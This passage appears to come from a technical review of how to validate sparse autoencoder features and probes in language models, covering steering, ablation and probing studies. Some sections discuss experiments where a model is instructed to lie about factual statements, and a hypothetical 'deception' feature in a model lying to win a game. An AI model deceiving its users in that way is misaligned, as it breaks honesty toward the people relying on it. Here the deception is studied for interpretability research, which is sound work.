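Retraining repeats a single method, whereas Campbell and Fiske's *multitrait-multimethod* table compares several methods across several concepts. This helps a researcher see whether scores agree because they measure the same concept or because they come from the same method. In the two examples below, a sparse feature, a linear probe and human raters each score the same texts for sentiment and politeness. All the numbers are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, from retrained SAEs, retrained probes and a second group of raters, and the rest are correlations.

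In the first example, the scores appear to measure the two concepts:

| | Sentiment: feature | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: raters | Politeness: feature | Politeness: probe | Politeness: raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: feature | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Sentiment: probe | 0.72 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Sentiment: raters | 0.72 | 0.77 | (0.92) | | | |
| Politeness: feature | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | (0.85) | | |
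| Politeness: probe | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.72 | (0.90) | |
| Politeness: raters | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.77 | (0.92) |

Scores that different methods give the same concept correlate at 0.72 to 0.77, while scores for different concepts correlate at 0.25 or less, even when they come from the same method.

The second example has a shared method effect:

| | Sentiment: feature | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: raters | Politeness: feature | Politeness: probe | Politeness: raters |
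|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: feature | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Sentiment: probe | 0.74 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Sentiment: raters | 0.36 | 0.41 | (0.92) | | | |
| Politeness: feature | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.07 | (0.85) | | |
| Politeness: probe | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.74 | (0.90) | |
| Politeness: raters | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.41 | (0.92) |

The sentiment feature and the sentiment probe correlate at 0.74, slightly higher than before. But the sentiment feature also correlates at 0.59 with the politeness feature, and at only 0.36 with people's ratings of sentiment. The features and probes all read the same activations, and they might all be responding to something else in them, such as text length. Unreliability can't explain the poor agreement with the raters, because reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.92 would allow a correlation of up to 0.88. Retraining wouldn't expose the problem,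 since the reliabilities are the same in both tables.

No published study appears to have filled in a table like this for SAE features. *Case Study* prints one with two SAE seeds, probing and an analysis of the model's weights as its methods, but it fills in only the comparison between seeds, which it rates as low to moderate. Its claim that no comparisons across methods exist is too strong, because Chanin and colleagues compared features with probes for first letters, and Mueller and colleagues did so for tense, voice, sentiment and domain. Neither study included human ratings as a third method. Mueller and colleagues' sentences would be a convenient place to start, because the grammar already varies the concepts independently and people could easily rate them.

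## Experiments that change the features inside the model

Suppose a "French text" feature passes every test with edited texts. To find out whether the model uses the feature, a researcher has to keep the text the same and change the feature while the model is running.

### Removal and steering

A feature with score $z_i$ and direction $d_i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstructed activation. Removal subtracts that contribution,

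$$x' = x - z_i d_i$$

and the later layers continue from $x'$. The rest of the activation stays as it was, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Steering adds some amount of the direction instead:

$$x' = x + \alpha d_i$$

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes steering as a tool for developers and bases it on the linear representation hypothesis. If concepts are directions, moving an activation along one of them should move the computation toward that concept. The researcher chooses the steering strength $\alpha$, so the change can be far larger than any that occurs naturally.

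If a researcher removes the feature and the model stops continuing a French recipe in French, its output on that recipe depended on the feature's contribution. On an English text, the feature's score is zero, so there is nothing to remove. If adding the feature's direction to an English text makes the model switch to French, the later layers can produce French from that direction, though the model might never do so in ordinary use.

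Removing one feature is also different from removing the concept. If ten features carry information about French, nine of them are still there.

### Decodable information that a model doesn't need

These experiments grew out of doubts about linear probes. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, both sentences in every pair were in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then probed the networks for tense. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the same type of network started from random vectors, the probe was only 61% accurate, even after training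 on ordinary pairs.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from the language model BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

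| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
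| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only six properties and the number of deleted directions varies widely between them. Deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins its predictions whichever directions they are. Phrase boundaries are a better example, because probes found them easily but BERT predicted words just as well without them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using them in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the layer they tested.

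### A truth probe split into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to sparse features. They gave Gemma-2-9B short factual statements on topics such as cities and inventors and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A linear probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by the probe's weight on each feature, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and separately by how much a small change in the feature's score would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the rankings are related, but most of the features the probe weights most heavily are not the ones the output is most sensitive to.

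Next, Tiwari and colleagues removed groups of features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features flipped about 6% when they ranked highly only on the probe's list, and 1% when they were chosen at random. The model always gave a valid answer. When the features were chosen using half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap was much smaller. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

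The comparison also favors the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the output. But sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, as a comparison of groups of 16 features makes clear:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
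| Highest probe weights | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest output sensitivity | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The 16 most sensitive features did worse than the shared ones. Sensitivity measures the effect per unit of score, and removing a feature that is hardly ever active changes almost nothing. Ranking by probe weight also ignores how active a feature is. The researchers chose the features in the top row using $z_i (w \cdot d_i)$, which takes activity into account. Those features flipped the most answers, even though the choice used no information about the output. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. The probe's weights alone were a poor guide to what the model uses, but they were a fairly good guide when combined with the features' activity.

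It is less clear what the shared features represent. They might carry evidence that a statement is true, or they might just favor the word "True". In a test on 800 statements, removing them flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". This is partly because the model had answered "True" 710 times, but "True" answers also flipped at a higher rate (12%) than "False" ones (4%). The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features did not make the model honest.

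The shared features also barely changed the probe's score. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction matters. But the shared features probably influenced the answers mostly through other directions. These results come from one layer of one model, with one SAE and one task.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper separation between the features that contribute to a probe's score and those that contribute to the next word. They traced both sets for each prompt using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but use sparse features to reproduce a layer's computation. Removing the features that contributed only to a toxicity probe's score lowered Gemma-2-2B's average toxicity score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word changed it every time and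 left the toxicity score at 102. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases.

The neat result for toxicity is partly due to how the researchers selected features, because they chose ones that contributed to one target and not the other. Measuring only the next word is also a narrow test, because a model might detect an insult several words before this affects its output.

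### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature's score comes from the encoder, while its effect comes from its direction and how later layers use it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats reading and writing as separate operations and notes that a feature may be interpretable in one without being interpretable in the other.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separately measured what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output in Gemma-2 models. They used the model's output weights to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most favors. A feature's *input score* is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they greatly increased the feature's activation while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and measured the resulting probability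 of the listed token that the model ranked highest.

One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model write "school" over and over. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair". Steering with it at moderate strength made the model write a sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at high strength the model wrote only "hair". Few features scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical in the last third.

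The "primary" feature failed as a steering tool, but it wasn't misnamed. The model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", which is what we'd expect from a feature that represents the current word. In general, activating a feature that represents a concept in the input should promote whatever usually follows that concept, which may not be more text about it. Activating a feature that detects insults, for example, might make a polite refusal more likely. So it is a mistake to reject a label just because steering doesn't make the model mention the concept.

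Selecting features by output score helps with steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published SAE scores on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. In their own replication, the selection raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The selection also drops the concepts whose features fail the test. Asking the model in the prompt scored about 1.07.

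### Why ordinary text can't reveal a feature's effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that observing a model on ordinary text generally doesn't determine what an intervention will do. Let $F(x)$ be the output the researcher cares about, such as the log-probability of an answer. Across a set of texts, the activations vary in some directions and not in others. Take a vector $v$ at right angles to all of that variation, and one of the observed activations, $x_1$. Then define a second model whose output is

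$$G(x) = F(x) + v \cdot (x - x_1)$$

On every text in the set, the added term is zero, so $F$ and $G$ give the same output, and every correlation, probe and AUROC computed from those texts is the same for both. But if a researcher edits the activation by $\Delta$, the effect on $G$ differs from the effect on $F$ by $v \cdot \Delta$. Unless $v$ and $\Delta$ are at right angles, this difference can be any number, so the data are compatible with an effect of any size in either direction.

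The argument applies only if the edit falls outside the directions in which the observed activations vary. In the experiments, almost all of each steering edit fell outside them, partly because Guo and colleagues compared at most eleven prompts at a time. A large and varied collection of texts would leave less room for disagreement.

A researcher with access to the model's weights can calculate the effect of a small edit $\Delta$ as $\Delta \cdot \nabla F(x)$, where the gradient $\nabla F$ gives the slope of the output in every direction. Guo and colleagues tested this by removing single features from four models. When removing a feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance mainly because it used only the last token, so it predicted no effect for features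 active elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked most important barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it is an illustration and not a typical case.

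### Comparison with a dictionary built from known concepts

An intervention is more informative if the researcher knows exactly what it should do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had worked out roughly how the model does this. It depends on three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two names appears first.

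They built a dictionary directly from these attributes. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. To change the answer from Mary to Anna inside the model, they subtracted the Mary vector and added the Anna vector. An edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same next word as it did with the real activation from the sentence whose answer is Anna.

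The SAEs had to make similar edits by removing one feature and adding another. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this measurement, a dictionary with one feature for every combination of names and positions could pass the test by overwriting the whole activation, without separating the attributes.

Standard SAEs did much worse than the dictionary built from known attributes. Two newer designs, gated SAEs and TopK SAEs, were competitive with it, especially when the researchers picked the features that worked best for each edit. They were less competitive when the researchers picked the features that best matched the attribute's label, which is closer to how people use named features. SAEs with random, frozen directions did much worse on this test, although random dictionaries came close to trained ones on the causal-editing test described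 earlier.

This is good evidence that a dictionary learned without labels can separate attributes the model uses. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The successful SAEs had trained on these same sentences, and standard SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than standard SAEs trained on the task. The TopK SAEs could use three features at a time, exactly the number of attributes. Makelov and colleagues also note that their sentences all follow templates and that they had to choose the attributes themselves.

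### From a change in behavior to a represented concept

Even when changing a feature changes the model's behavior, the model may not represent the concept by means of that feature.

Steering can push an activation far outside its normal range, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Guo and colleagues found that the gradient still predicted steering effects reasonably well when they added a feature's direction in an amount equal to its highest observed score. At five times that amount, the prediction was off by more than half for most features. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of features for first letters, avoids this problem by adding or removing only the amount a feature contributes. It compares the effects with those of random directions and unrelated letter features, all scaled to the same length.

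That comparison also helps account for side effects, since almost any disturbance can make a model worse at its task. Hoang and colleagues used a similar control in a task where the model had to find a trigger word in the prompt and output the label that went with it. Removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average, so the first nine mattered for this task in particular. But a feature can pass this control and still affect unrelated concepts, as Mueller and colleagues found when they steered with features for tense and sentiment.

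Backups can also hide a feature's importance, as they did with the two halves of the mouse brain region. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed attention heads, which move information between tokens, and later components partly repaired the damage. The amount of repair varied between inputs. Researchers can check for this by holding the later components at their original values or by removing the likely substitutes at the same time. A null result can also have a simpler cause. In a small artificial model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched a learned direction to a true one that pointed almost the opposite way. Steering then pushed the output below zero, where ReLU cut it off, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

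Even when changing a feature has a large, specific effect, the feature could usually have any of several roles. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many different prompts and compared the changes in the output. Only 3 of 239 features selected from copying, lookup, rule-following and translation tasks pushed the output in one consistent direction. Only 25 of about 10,600 features linked to facts about which country a city is in did so. The method found no clear pattern for most features, so these counts don't show that the rest have no stable role, but they do show why a single example can mislead. A feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt will make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" in another, so a researcher who tested it only on prompts about apples would wrongly conclude that it represents apples.

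### Predictions to make before the experiment

The advice from Hu and colleagues to predict the results first can help to separate several possible roles. For example, suppose a model that has been told to lie answers "False" to true statements, and that removing its "deception" feature makes it answer "True". The feature might represent an intention to mislead someone. It might represent the instruction to give false answers. Or it might simply make the word "False" more likely. These hypotheses predict different results in new situations:

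| Situation | Intention to mislead | Instruction to give false answers | The word "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lies to win a game, without being told to lie | Removal makes it honest | No change | No change, unless the lie uses that word |
| A teacher asks for wrong options for a quiz | No change | It offers correct options | No change |
| The model is told to lie, with "A" meaning true and "B" meaning false | Removal makes it honest | Removal makes it honest | No change |

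If the researcher writes down this table before the experiment, a result in the wrong cell counts against the label. Otherwise, almost any change in behavior could seem to fit the word "deception". The predictions should also cover the size of the effects. Removing the feature should change behavior most where its score was highest, and raising it in an honest conversation to the level seen during lies should make the model tell a lie that fits that conversation. If the model only starts talking about deception, the feature may represent the topic rather than the act of deceiving.

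In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard for explanations of a whole network. They treat an explanation as a simple program that should match the network at every step as well as in its final output. They also require that the output stay nearly the same when a step of the network is replaced with the program's version. Errors add up across steps, so checking each step on its own isn't enough. In the worst case, ten steps that are each right 98% of the time could together be wrong 20% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues applied the standard to two small models, one that does modular arithmetic and one that solves logic puzzles with five variables.

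Their replacement test could be applied to a single feature to test the measurement claim and the representation claim together. A researcher would ask people whether each text is French, set the "French text" feature to its typical score if they say yes and to zero if they say no, and let the model continue the text. If the continuations are nearly the same as those from the unmodified model, the label captures what the model gets from the feature. Texts on which they differ would show what the label leaves out. A feature the model ignores would also pass, so the researcher should predict that swapping the yes and no answers will make the model's French worse, then repeat the test with the answers swapped.
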